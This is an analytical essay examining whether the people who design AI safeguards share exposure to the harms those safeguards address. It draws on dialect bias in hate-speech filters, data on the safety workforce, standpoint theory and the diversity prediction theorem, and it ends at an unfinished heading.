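# Who designs AI safeguards, and do they share exposure to the harms?

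## What does the argument claim?

The people who work on AI safety, which means preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, are a fairly small group. Most of them are men and most live in North America or Europe, while many of the harms of AI systems now in use fall on people elsewhere or on minorities within those regions. Since about 2018, a number of researchers and advocates have argued that safety teams overlook some harms, or treat them as minor, because their members are unlikely to suffer them. If the argument is right, it affects whom AI companies should hire and consult, and what they should test before releasing a system.

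Hate-speech filters are an early and well-measured case. Engineers build such a filter by training a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "abusive" and "normal", on examples that people have labelled. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled Twitter posts. They then tested the classifiers on tweets by users whose wording closely matched African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on tweets by users whose wording matched that of white Americans. One classifier marked 17% of the African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. The gap ran in the same direction for all five classifiers in nearly every category. Some of it may reflect real differences in how often the two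 groups use words associated with abuse, and the researchers had no independent record of which tweets were abusive. When they compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, the gap usually shrank but remained in most categories, and it reversed in a few.

The usual test before release would not have revealed this. Engineers hold back part of the labelled examples (here a fifth) and check whether the classifier agrees with the labels. If the people who wrote the labels misread the dialect, the held-back labels contain the same misreading, and the classifier scores well by repeating it. An annotator (a person who labels examples) who spoke African American English might have objected. But *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that non-speakers are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers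 hire annotators. For one of the five datasets, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela. A 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), suggests that unfamiliarity with the dialect caused some of the misreadings. Annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once the experimenters told them its likely dialect.

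Davidson and colleagues found the gap by comparing two rates, which anyone with the data could have done. But a development team will only run that comparison if someone on it suspects a problem, and the argument is largely about who is likely to suspect one.

### Terms

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harm from an AI system, such as a rule, a filter, a training method, a test, or a condition on release. A hate-speech filter is a safeguard against abuse, but it can also harm people whose ordinary speech it blocks. Exposure is how likely a person is to suffer a given harm, and how badly. A person's exposure varies from harm to harm. For example, an engineer in San Francisco may have almost no exposure to dialect filtering, but about as much as anyone else to a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help. Affected people are those with high exposure to a harm from a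 deployed system, whether or not they use it.

"AI safety" has two senses, and much of the dispute depends on which one is meant. In the narrow sense, it covers research and policy on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable AI. In the wide sense, it covers all work to prevent harm from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to users. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes a November 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used the wide sense. She listed risks ranging from "threats to humanity as a whole" to threats to "our most vulnerable populations".

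Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers would agree with the wide definition if asked, yet often speak and act as if the field were only about catastrophes from future systems. The two philosophers want the field to adopt the wide definition in practice, because a discipline's boundaries affect who works with whom, which research people take seriously and whom governments treat as experts. Much of what the wide definition adds is currently called AI ethics research, which studies harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks that developed in relative isolation.

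The definition of "AI safety" can settle the argument before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the broad definition, Davidson and colleagues were doing AI safety, so the field caught the fault in the filters. Under the narrow one, they were outsiders, and the field either missed the fault or never took on the job of looking for it. Critics and defenders can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether safety researchers were negligent just by using different definitions.

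### The premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who design safeguards differ from affected people in their exposure to many harms.
2. A person's exposure to a harm changes whether she notices it, or how much she cares about preventing it.
3. What safety workers notice and care about shapes which harms they define, test for and fix.
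4. So safety teams miss or underrate some of the harms that fall on other people.

The conclusion also requires the assumption, usually unstated, that nothing else alerts a team to harms its members aren't exposed to. User complaints, outside audits, regulators, journalists and paid testers can all do this. If they work quickly, the practical loss could be small even if all the premises are true. The claim that teams miss "some harms" is also modest, since hardly anyone would deny that every team has blind spots. The important questions are how many harms are missed for this reason, how serious they are, and whether a different team would have caught them in time.

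No remedy follows directly from the conclusion. A company could hire affected people, consult them, train its present staff or commission better statistics. Giving people the skills to fill existing jobs is also different from giving them a part in decisions.

### Knowledge, incentive and legitimacy

At least three different claims travel under the same heading, and evidence for one of them may be irrelevant to another.

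In the knowledge version of the argument, affected people know things that others do not. A speaker of African American English can tell that a tweet is a joke between friends when someone unfamiliar with the dialect sees an insult. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, makes this kind of case globally for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. She writes that current safety frameworks often overlook the lived experience of communities in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, and so risk missing "crucial insights". Lived experience is knowledge a person gains by going through something rather than studying it, and philosophers who work on standpoint theory have tried to say when it gives an advantage. Experiments can test the knowledge version by showing the same material to people with high and low exposure and comparing what they find. Its weakness is that people can pass knowledge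 on to others. In Sap's experiment, the annotators improved, without being replaced, after they received a single piece of information about dialect.

The incentive version of the argument is that people guard best against what could hurt them or those close to them, so a harm can remain a low priority even when everyone on the team has read about it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, comes close to this when it says that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" and has little to do with severity. The incentive version predicts the same pattern, but Silva's explanation goes beyond self-interest. She draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as representing all of humanity.

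One could test this by checking which of the harms that safety workers already know about attract money and effort. The dialect problem has been in print since 2019. In 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. This suggests that publishing a fault is not enough to get it fixed, although the test compared languages rather than dialects of English, and slow progress may just mean that the problem is hard.

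The legitimacy version is the moral claim that people who bear a risk have a right to a say in decisions about it, even if their participation makes the resulting system no safer. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) leans toward this view. It argues that what companies present as objective risk reflects human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that technical vocabulary sidelines questions of rights and accountability. The legitimacy version needs only the first premise, that the people deciding are not the people bearing the risk, and a principle about who may impose risks on whom. An experiment showing that outsiders detect harms just as well as affected people would seriously weaken the knowledge version but not this one. Opponents need other objections, such as that elected governments already give affected people a say, or that a widely used AI system affects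 almost everyone and no workable process could include them all.

### Diversity of what?

Calls for "diverse teams" often fail to distinguish three kinds of diversity: identity (attributes such as gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation), exposure (which harms the team's members could suffer) and discipline (what they have studied). A team can have one kind without the others. In the filter case, Davidson and colleagues caution that not all African Americans use African American English and that not all of its users are African American. A company could therefore hire a Black engineer who is no more familiar with the dialect than her colleagues. A white linguist who had studied it for years might spot the fault immediately, despite having no exposure to the harm.

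Some papers mix different kinds of diversity in making this argument. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for diversity "in all the meanings" of the word, naming gender, cultural background and ethnicity, then cites evidence that cognitive diversity improves decisions as a reason to bring in social scientists and philosophers. Evidence that a mix of disciplines helps doesn't show that a mix of ethnicities does, or vice versa. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of recommended practices for companies, states that a diverse project team can "effectively eliminate bias". This claim is much stronger than the premises support, because a team may notice more harms and still lack the data, time or authority to remove them.

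*The Elephant in the Room: Why AI Safety Demands Diverse Teams* (Rostcheck and Scheibling, 2024) argues mainly for diversity of discipline, rather than of gender or race. Rostcheck and Scheibling write that teams working on alignment (making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human norms) lean heavily towards machine-learning experts and rely on mathematical frameworks, such as game theory, that oversimplify real conflicts. They propose treating alignment as a social science problem and bringing in people from psychology, social work, education, negotiation and similar fields. Teachers, therapists and parole officers, they say, regularly get good results in messy situations with incomplete information and limited power. This may well be good advice, but therapists and negotiators could have the same exposure to harm as the engineers they join, and the paper gives little support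 to the premises above.

### From 2018 to 2026

Early versions of the argument were about AI research in general. In a 2018 interview, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar warned that the field's lack of diversity made it more likely that nobody would notice potential harms until products were on the market. Croeser and Eckersley (2019) took up her warning in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*. On motive and attention, they added that it is easier to forget that data from an unjust world carries that world's flaws if one's "profession and identity are correlated with privilege and security". These early versions already involve both knowledge and incentive, but without separating them.

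In July 2023 Lazar and Nelson turned the criticism on AI safety as a field in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in the journal *Science*. Governments and companies were funding the field, and Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that major companies were investing in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They objected to the field's choice of problems and methods, so their criticism bears more on the third premise than on the make-up of the workforce. That November Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting that brought together safety researchers and researchers on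 fairness and accountability, recorded in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

By 2026, writers were combining these arguments. BlackPressUSA's *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026) discusses both the limited representation of Black Americans in AI development and the effects that Black workers, students and entrepreneurs already feel. Silva used measurements of published research to examine the complaint. She also returned to the filters, noting that several papers had found that toxicity classifiers and other safety measures harm speakers of African American English, and that their authors framed and published the findings as ethics research.

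### What would count against each premise

The premise that safety workers differ from other people in their exposure to harm has to be checked for each harm. It would be false for any harm they are as likely to suffer as everyone else, and catastrophes that affect everyone are the obvious candidates. Figures on gender and country of residence are only a rough guide to exposure, since a woman in London and a woman in Nairobi may share some exposures and not others.

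The best evidence against the premise that exposure changes what people notice or care about would be a well-run comparison in which people with high and low exposure found the same harms and gave them the same weight. A result from Davidson and colleagues seems to point that way, but it is better evidence against relying on expertise or goodwill. One of their five datasets had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and the classifier trained on it still marked African American English tweets as sexist at almost twice the rate of other tweets. The activists were there for their expertise, and nothing indicates that they spoke the dialect. Research that Sabadin and colleagues review also links ratings to beliefs, finding that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found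 that the scores of PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, match the ratings of annotators with some attitudes and identities better than those of others. If beliefs turned out to explain most of the differences between raters, selecting people by group membership would be a poor way to get the benefit.

One premise of the argument is that what team members notice affects what they test. This would be false if law, customers or management set the tests regardless of who was on the team, or if workers regularly raised harms but were overruled. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) offers some support for the premise. In an experiment on choosing software requirements, pairs that included LGBTQ participants more consistently rejected requirements that put fairness at risk, though the study was not designed to generalise statistically. *The role of team diversity in AI systems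 development* (2026) reports that practitioners believe diverse teams catch harms earlier. This is weaker evidence because people who value diverse teams may credit them with successes that had other causes.

The conclusion would be in doubt if safety teams had already listed most of the harms that outsiders raised after release and had plans to deal with them, or if teams with much higher exposure left the same gaps. Silva said in advance what would prove her expectations wrong, which is rare in this literature. One expectation would have failed if research on race had risen alongside research on safety at the main machine-learning conferences. She reports no such rise, and says her other expectations also held. But her counts cover what researchers publish, and a topic can be missing from a field because of funding, training or the division of labour with a neighbouring field, regardless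 of how exposed its researchers are.

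## Who works on AI safety, and which harms are they exposed to?

Testing the argument's first premise requires information about who designs safeguards and which harms they could suffer. Even the size of the field is uncertain. Researchers have collected a fair amount of data on gender, a little on country, and almost none on the harms.

### How many people there are

The usual estimate is that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety. It comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. He estimated that roughly 600 people worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.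 His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100.

Several readers replied that McAleese's count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations known for AI safety. Many academics do safety research full-time without using the label, and he thought these omissions outweighed any overcounting. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical workers, but the list gave it 10. He also said that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy for the size of the field. The list also overcounts in places. It credits a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a researcher there guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind.

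Only one of the 70 entries on the technical list names a Chinese university. Yet China and the United States are extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). The apparent concentration of safety workers in North America and Europe may therefore be partly due to searches that missed Chinese groups.

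A newer count for the large companies comes from Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, but it is hard to interpret. According to Mentat's digest of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists, drawn up about six months earlier, have 25 people at OpenAI and 105 at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Growth can hardly explain a gap that large. The two were probably counting different jobs, since Olson's definition of a safety role is unknown and could include content moderation or policy staff. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would raise his total to nearly 1,400.

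Nobody seems to have repeated the full count for 2026. The number is probably well above 1,100 by now, because fellowships (training programmes that last a few months) were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people this year, according to one estimate from the spring. Many of those people won't stay in the field. By any of these counts, the field is tiny compared with the rest of the AI industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development since 2010, although postings don't directly measure how many people work in the industry.

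### Gender

The best-known survey of alignment researchers dates from spring 2024, so it may not describe the field today. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers for AE Studio, a software company, and published the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They report about nine men for every woman, but also that 84% of the sample was male. Both figures can be right if about 9% were women and the other 7% gave another answer or none. Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves politically progressive, and four people called themselves conservative.

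Nearly all the respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, and AE Studio promised to donate $40 to safety organisations for each eligible response. The sample therefore favours people who read the forum and are willing to fill in surveys. Some respondents named OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as their employer, but none named Google DeepMind. The survey is decent evidence that the forum's alignment community was overwhelmingly male, but weaker evidence about company or government teams whose members don't spend time there.

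AI research as a whole was also mostly male, though less so. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers. Men gave 81% of the responses and women 18%. On these numbers, the proportion of women in the alignment community was about half that in AI research. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to respond to each survey, and fewer than 8% of those contacted for the AI research survey did.

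More recent data come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 newcomers with about 100 experienced researchers, called mentors, in each cohort. An unsigned 2026 analysis of its application records, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, gives the gender of applicants and shows how many of them passed, meaning that they met the mentors' standard. (For cohorts 7 and 8 the analysis used a stand-in for that judgement.)

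| Cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Share who were women | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24.4% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 845 | 27.0% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 700 | 29.3% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31.3% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The share of women among applicants rose with each cohort, from 126 of 517 to 430 of 1,373. Pass rates showed no such trend, with women passing at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and a lower rate in the other two. Across all four, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed.

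Most of the gender imbalance in cohort 10 was already present among the applicants, and the selection process added little. Of the 107 people who passed, 30 (28%) were women. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about 36 would have passed, raising their share to 32%. If equal numbers of women and men had applied and pass rates had stayed the same, women would have made up about 46% of those who passed.

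The data can't show that selection was perfectly even-handed, because so few people passed. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate in cohort 10 is 4.9% to 9.8% for women and 6.7% to 10.2% for men, which is consistent with a moderate bias against women or a slight one in their favour. Many applicants also gave no gender: 38%, based on the 2,210 completed applications listed for cohort 10 in the companion page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* If men were more likely than women to leave the question blank, the true share of women was lower than 31%.

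The field may still be partly responsible for a lopsided applicant pool, because people decide whether to apply after looking at who already works there and what the programme seems to reward. The pool also depends on who studied computer science, who heard about the fellowship and who could afford to spend months on it. The MATS figures show that the imbalance arose before selection, but not who or what caused it.

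MATS mentors choose which applicants to take and largely determine what they work on, so the mentors' exposure to harm probably matters more to the argument than the fellows' does. MATS reported 12 men for every woman among its mentors in winter 2023–24, compared with four for every woman among the fellows they supervised. The mentor figures are nearly three years old, and the ratio may have improved since.

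The senior ranks will change slowly even if the intake keeps improving. Suppose 60 of 600 technical researchers were women, and 100 new fellows joined, 28 of them women. The share of women would rise from 10% to just under 13%. Any change the new cohorts bring to what safety teams notice will have to wait until several more cohorts have joined or some of their members run teams.

### Country, race, class and disability

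The best data on where researchers work again cover AI research in general rather than AI safety. Respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Only 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those were in China or India. That leaves about 7% of all respondents in the other 45 low- and middle-income countries, where a very large number of the world's AI users live. The survey was in English and went to people who had published in English, so it probably understates research in countries where less work is published in English.

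Country of work is also a poor guide to where someone comes from. A researcher who grew up in Dhaka and moved to London at 25 counts as British in these figures, but she may know how a chatbot behaves in Bengali and have parents who rely on one. The figures would also count people from California as Kenyan if a company hired them to staff a new office in Nairobi.

Hardly any data on race is specific to AI safety. The MATS analysis includes race but describes the results as hard to interpret, because most groups are small and many applicants to cohort 9 left the question blank. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) covers AI work more broadly. The researchers surveyed 1,260 professionals between November 2023 and March 2024 and received 796 complete responses. They asked about race, disability and gender, and found that disabled employees had a worse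 experience at work than their colleagues. But the researchers belonged to groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and recruited heavily through those groups' mailing lists, so, as they acknowledge, minorities are probably overrepresented in the sample. The survey can be used to compare people's experiences at work, but not to estimate what proportion of the workforce is Black or disabled.

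Company figures are old, and they cover whole companies or research divisions. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) still uses a 2019 report, in which women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. These figures predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and most of the teams that now design chatbot safeguards didn't exist at the time.

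Class is harder to measure. The closest available measure is education, though people with degrees may still have grown up poor. In MATS cohorts 6 to 9, at least 96% of applicants had a degree and about 2% had never been to college. People without a degree are a majority of adults in most countries, but they are almost entirely absent from MATS, one of the main routes into the field.

Some official efforts, such as the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, are easier to examine because they publish their experts' names, so anyone can look up where the experts work. The lists don't include the experts' class backgrounds, disabilities or life experiences.

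There are no public figures on the race, class background or disability of AI safety workers as a whole, and none on the make-up of the safety teams inside the large companies or the government AI institutes. Claims that the people who write safeguards are mostly white, affluent or able-bodied currently rest on personal impressions and knowledge of related professions, though they may well be true.

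### From identity to exposure

The premise is about exposure to harm, and better demographic data would still only describe identity. The closest attempt to measure exposure directly is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered the same questions over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts who took part between September and November 2025, 214 finished all three rounds.

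The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, unemployment and AI-assisted weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, scoring seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it.

Vulnerability scores were highest for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", the study's term for members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use AI. Both groups had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. AI developers typically scored 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to the danger of lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation rather than to the harms that fall directly on the public. Companies that supply data and computing power mostly scored 2.

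The order was nearly reversed for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) scored 4 or 5 on most risks, while affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the incentives are misaligned, because those best placed to prevent a harm are not those who suffer most from it. Their conclusion is close to the incentive version of the argument, applied to institutions.

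Employees of those institutions may still be personally exposed to harm. In the study, an AI developer is an organisation, with assets and a reputation as well as staff. Its engineers are also users and members of the public. They receive the same scam calls as everyone else, and an automated system may turn down their mortgage applications too. The categories are also very broad. "Affected stakeholder" covers both a banker in Toronto and a street trader in Lagos, and the ratings don't show how much the two might differ.

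It is also normal for the people who manage a risk to be different from those who bear it. Saeri and colleagues give the examples of aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is most vulnerable and engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for prevention. Those industries close much of the gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and few people would say a drug company needs chemists with heart disease to make a safe heart medicine. For AI, the researchers say, such mechanisms are new or absent. For now, that makes it more important whether people inside AI companies are exposed to the harms, but putting these mechanisms in place would work whoever those people were.

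The panel's make-up resembled the field's. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% were in North America (91) or Europe (76). Poorer countries had little representation, with three experts in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Men made up 68% of those who answered the question on gender, and women 26%. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, so someone wrongly accused of fraud by an AI system could join only if they were also a professional in the field. Only nine of the 227 who described their employer worked at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models, although the experts held these companies most responsible.

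This panel nevertheless concluded that ordinary people were the most vulnerable. So people with comfortable jobs in rich countries can recognise, at least in general terms, that others are more exposed than they are. That counts against the strongest reading of the second premise, that people fail to see harms they don't share. But suspecting that a filter will mark a friendly tweet as abuse takes much more specific knowledge than agreeing that the public is vulnerable to discrimination.

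Saeri and colleagues' definition of vulnerability helps explain why demographic data are only a proxy. It covers both how much an actor interacts with or depends on AI systems and how badly the actor would be hurt if something went wrong. A person can be high on one and low on the other. A safety researcher may use AI all day and constantly encounter its errors, but she has savings, a supportive employer and the skill to notice when an answer is wrong. A man who has never used a chatbot can lose his housing benefit because an official's software wrongly flagged his claim, and that could make him homeless.

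How well identity predicts exposure depends on the harm. Gender predicts exposure to sexual deepfakes fairly well, since most victims are women. For the hate-speech filters that Davidson and colleagues tested, exposure depends on how a person writes, which race predicts only loosely. For errors in welfare software, it depends on whether someone claims benefits. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Hausa, it depends on whether someone relies on Hausa and has no doctor nearby. No survey of safety workers records any of these last three factors.

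The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues hints that researchers and the public worry about the same things when they share the exposure. Asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, the researchers had the same top three as a sample of the British public: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Nearly anyone with an internet connection can suffer these, so the agreement is weak evidence about harms that fall on a small part of the population. An average of the British public would also hide such harms. A large majority of the researchers agreed that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others, but only 4.5% of their answers to an open question about their greatest worry concerned bias.

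To test the first premise properly, someone would have to ask safety workers and a sample of the public the same questions, such as whether an automated system has ever refused them a job, a loan or a benefit, whether a chatbot has failed to understand their language, and whether anyone has used AI to impersonate or humiliate them or a family member. This wouldn't be expensive. Berg and colleagues persuaded about 125 alignment researchers to complete long questionnaires on their personalities and moral values, and adding a page about their experiences of harm from AI would have taken them only a few more minutes.

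## Why might exposure to a harm help a person understand it?

Differences in exposure matter to the knowledge version of the argument only if exposure teaches people something that others find hard to learn. Feminist philosophers and sociologists have argued that it often does. Their argument requires affected people to know more than others about certain questions. A separate, statistical argument is that groups judge better when their members make different mistakes, and it can work even if affected people know less than others.

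### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory grew out of Hegel's argument that the relationship between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Lukács turned this into an account of what workers could learn about capitalism, and in the 1970s several feminist thinkers adapted it to relations between women and men. The philosopher Sandra Harding argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) that what people do all day limits what they can find out. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do the cooking, cleaning and caring, which frees men in senior jobs to spend their time on abstract work. The better the women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work, and caring comes to look like something women do by nature. A researcher who starts from these women's daily lives will ask who assigned them these tasks,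 and what the economy would look like if nobody had.

Harding also explains why ordinary scientific method can miss such errors. When different teams repeat an experiment, values that vary between the teams cause differences in the results, which researchers can correct for. Repetition doesn't reveal an assumption that every team shares. Testing a hate-speech filter against held-back labels has the same weakness on a small scale, because the test can't reveal an assumption that all the labelers share.

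Harding proposes starting research from the lives of people at the bottom of a social order. She claims only that these lives supply better questions; the answers may lie elsewhere, for example with policymakers. The researcher doesn't have to be one of the people concerned, since Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. On this view, a team of well-paid men in California could do this research if they learned how a benefits claimant or a Hausa speaker fares when using their systems. Her argument therefore supports changing who is on the team only indirectly.

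The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, gives a better reason to have affected people inside. In 1940 almost 60% of employed African American women were domestic workers. They cooked and raised children in white households without belonging to them, a position Collins calls "outsider within". They could see wealthy white families up close, as their own husbands could not, and without the illusions those families had about themselves. The sociologist Judith Rollins took a job as a domestic worker for her research. Her employers once talked in the kitchen as though she weren't there, and did not seem to notice when she took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes. In AI, the nearest equivalent may be the contract annotator, who works with a company's system every day but does not take part in its meetings.

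Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, separates standpoint theory into two claims. The first is that a person's social location, her place in a system of work and power, shapes and limits what she knows. The second, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis, is that people dismissed as uneducated or unreliable may know things that privileged people don't know, or would rather not know. Her main example comes from a detective novel by Barbara Neely, in which Blanche, a Black housekeeper, solves a murder in the white family she works for. Blanche overhears conversations, empties the bins and can ask other domestic workers about the family's history. She also has to read her employers accurately because her living depends on it, and she has no stake in believing their story. A novel can't prove that the advantage exists, but this one illustrates two possible sources of it, better access to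 evidence and a stronger motive to interpret it correctly.

Wylie stresses that this advantage is not automatic. She distinguishes a social location, which a person has already, from a standpoint, which people reach by thinking critically, usually together, about how their position affects what they and others know. Collins likewise writes that the standpoint of Black women may not be clear to Black women themselves. Oppression also deprives people of knowledge. Wylie's example is workers in Mexico's export factories, who know exactly how managers make them do more work but may lack the information to explain why the factory moved there from West Virginia. Similarly, a delivery rider may know that an app penalizes him for refusing jobs at night without knowing whether the cause is a deliberate rule, a badly chosen training target or a bug.

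This argument risks becoming circular. If a member of an affected group misses a harm, a defender can always reply that she had not yet achieved the standpoint, and then no observation could count against the theory. Wylie avoids this by treating the advantage as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each problem. She also describes a case in which location alone seems to have been enough to give the advantage. Research on gender in archaeology expanded in the 1990s largely through the work of women from the first cohorts of archaeologists that were more than 20% female. Nearly half of those at the field's first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any link with feminism, yet this research challenged sexist assumptions across the discipline. But the women's movement was influencing many disciplines in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from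 the women's presence in archaeology.

### Testimony that hearers discount

A safety team can't use an affected person's knowledge if it doesn't believe her. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the term in her title for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her central example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the jury still convicts him. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson, so their prejudice keeps them from learning what he knows, as well as depriving him of his freedom.

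Fricker notes that a milder prejudice, such as one against an accent, can slightly lower a speaker's credibility, and that this is sometimes enough to stop a hearer from accepting what she says. In the most severe cases, Fricker says in an interview (Fricker and Law), the speaker's words do not even register.

Fricker doesn't count honest mistakes as testimonial injustice. An engineer with thousands of user reports to read will wrongly dismiss some of them without any prejudice. But a safeguard can itself damage a witness's credibility. If a filter has marked a woman's posts as abusive, the employee who reads her appeal already has a reason to distrust her, and that reason comes from the system she is complaining about. Fricker argues that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth. This standard rules out both ignoring affected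 people and believing them whatever they say.

### How different mistakes can cancel out

To illustrate the statistical argument, suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers about asylum claims would harm someone who followed them. The true rate is 30%, and three judges estimate 10%, 20% and 45%, an average of 25%.

| Judge | Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (30) | Squared distance from the average (25) |
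|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 400 | 225 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| C | 45 | 225 | 400 |
| Average | 25 | 241.7 | 216.7 |

According to the social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, a crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Here, the crowd is off by 5 points, so its squared error is 25, which equals the average squared error of 241.7 minus the variance of 216.7. This holds because each judge's error is the difference between her estimate and the average, plus the difference between the average and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the judges' differences from the average add up to zero.

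Judge C might be an asylum seeker who has heard so many stories of bad advice that she overestimates the problem. She is less accurate than judge B, but she improves the group's estimate because her error runs in the opposite direction from the others'. Without her, the average would be 15%, which is 15 points too low instead of 5.

The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show that varied groups do better. If C had said 90%, the variance would have risen almost sixfold, to 1,266.7. But the average individual error would have risen even more, to 1,366.7, and the group's estimate would have been 40%, twice as far from the truth as before. Variety helps only if it doesn't add too much individual error. People with different identities may also give the same estimate. Three judges from three continents who have read the same guidelines might all say 20%, and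 then the variance is zero and the group is no better than any one of them.

Averaging also suits only some safety decisions. If one annotator in ten recognises a sentence as a threat and the other nine don't understand the slang, the average will mostly reflect the nine who missed it. The team would do better to ask her why she disagrees because, as standpoint theorists argue, she may know something the others don't. According to research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), variety matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. The case for varied judges is therefore stronger when a team is estimating how harmful a system is than when it is working out how to fix it.

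### Does diversity beat ability?

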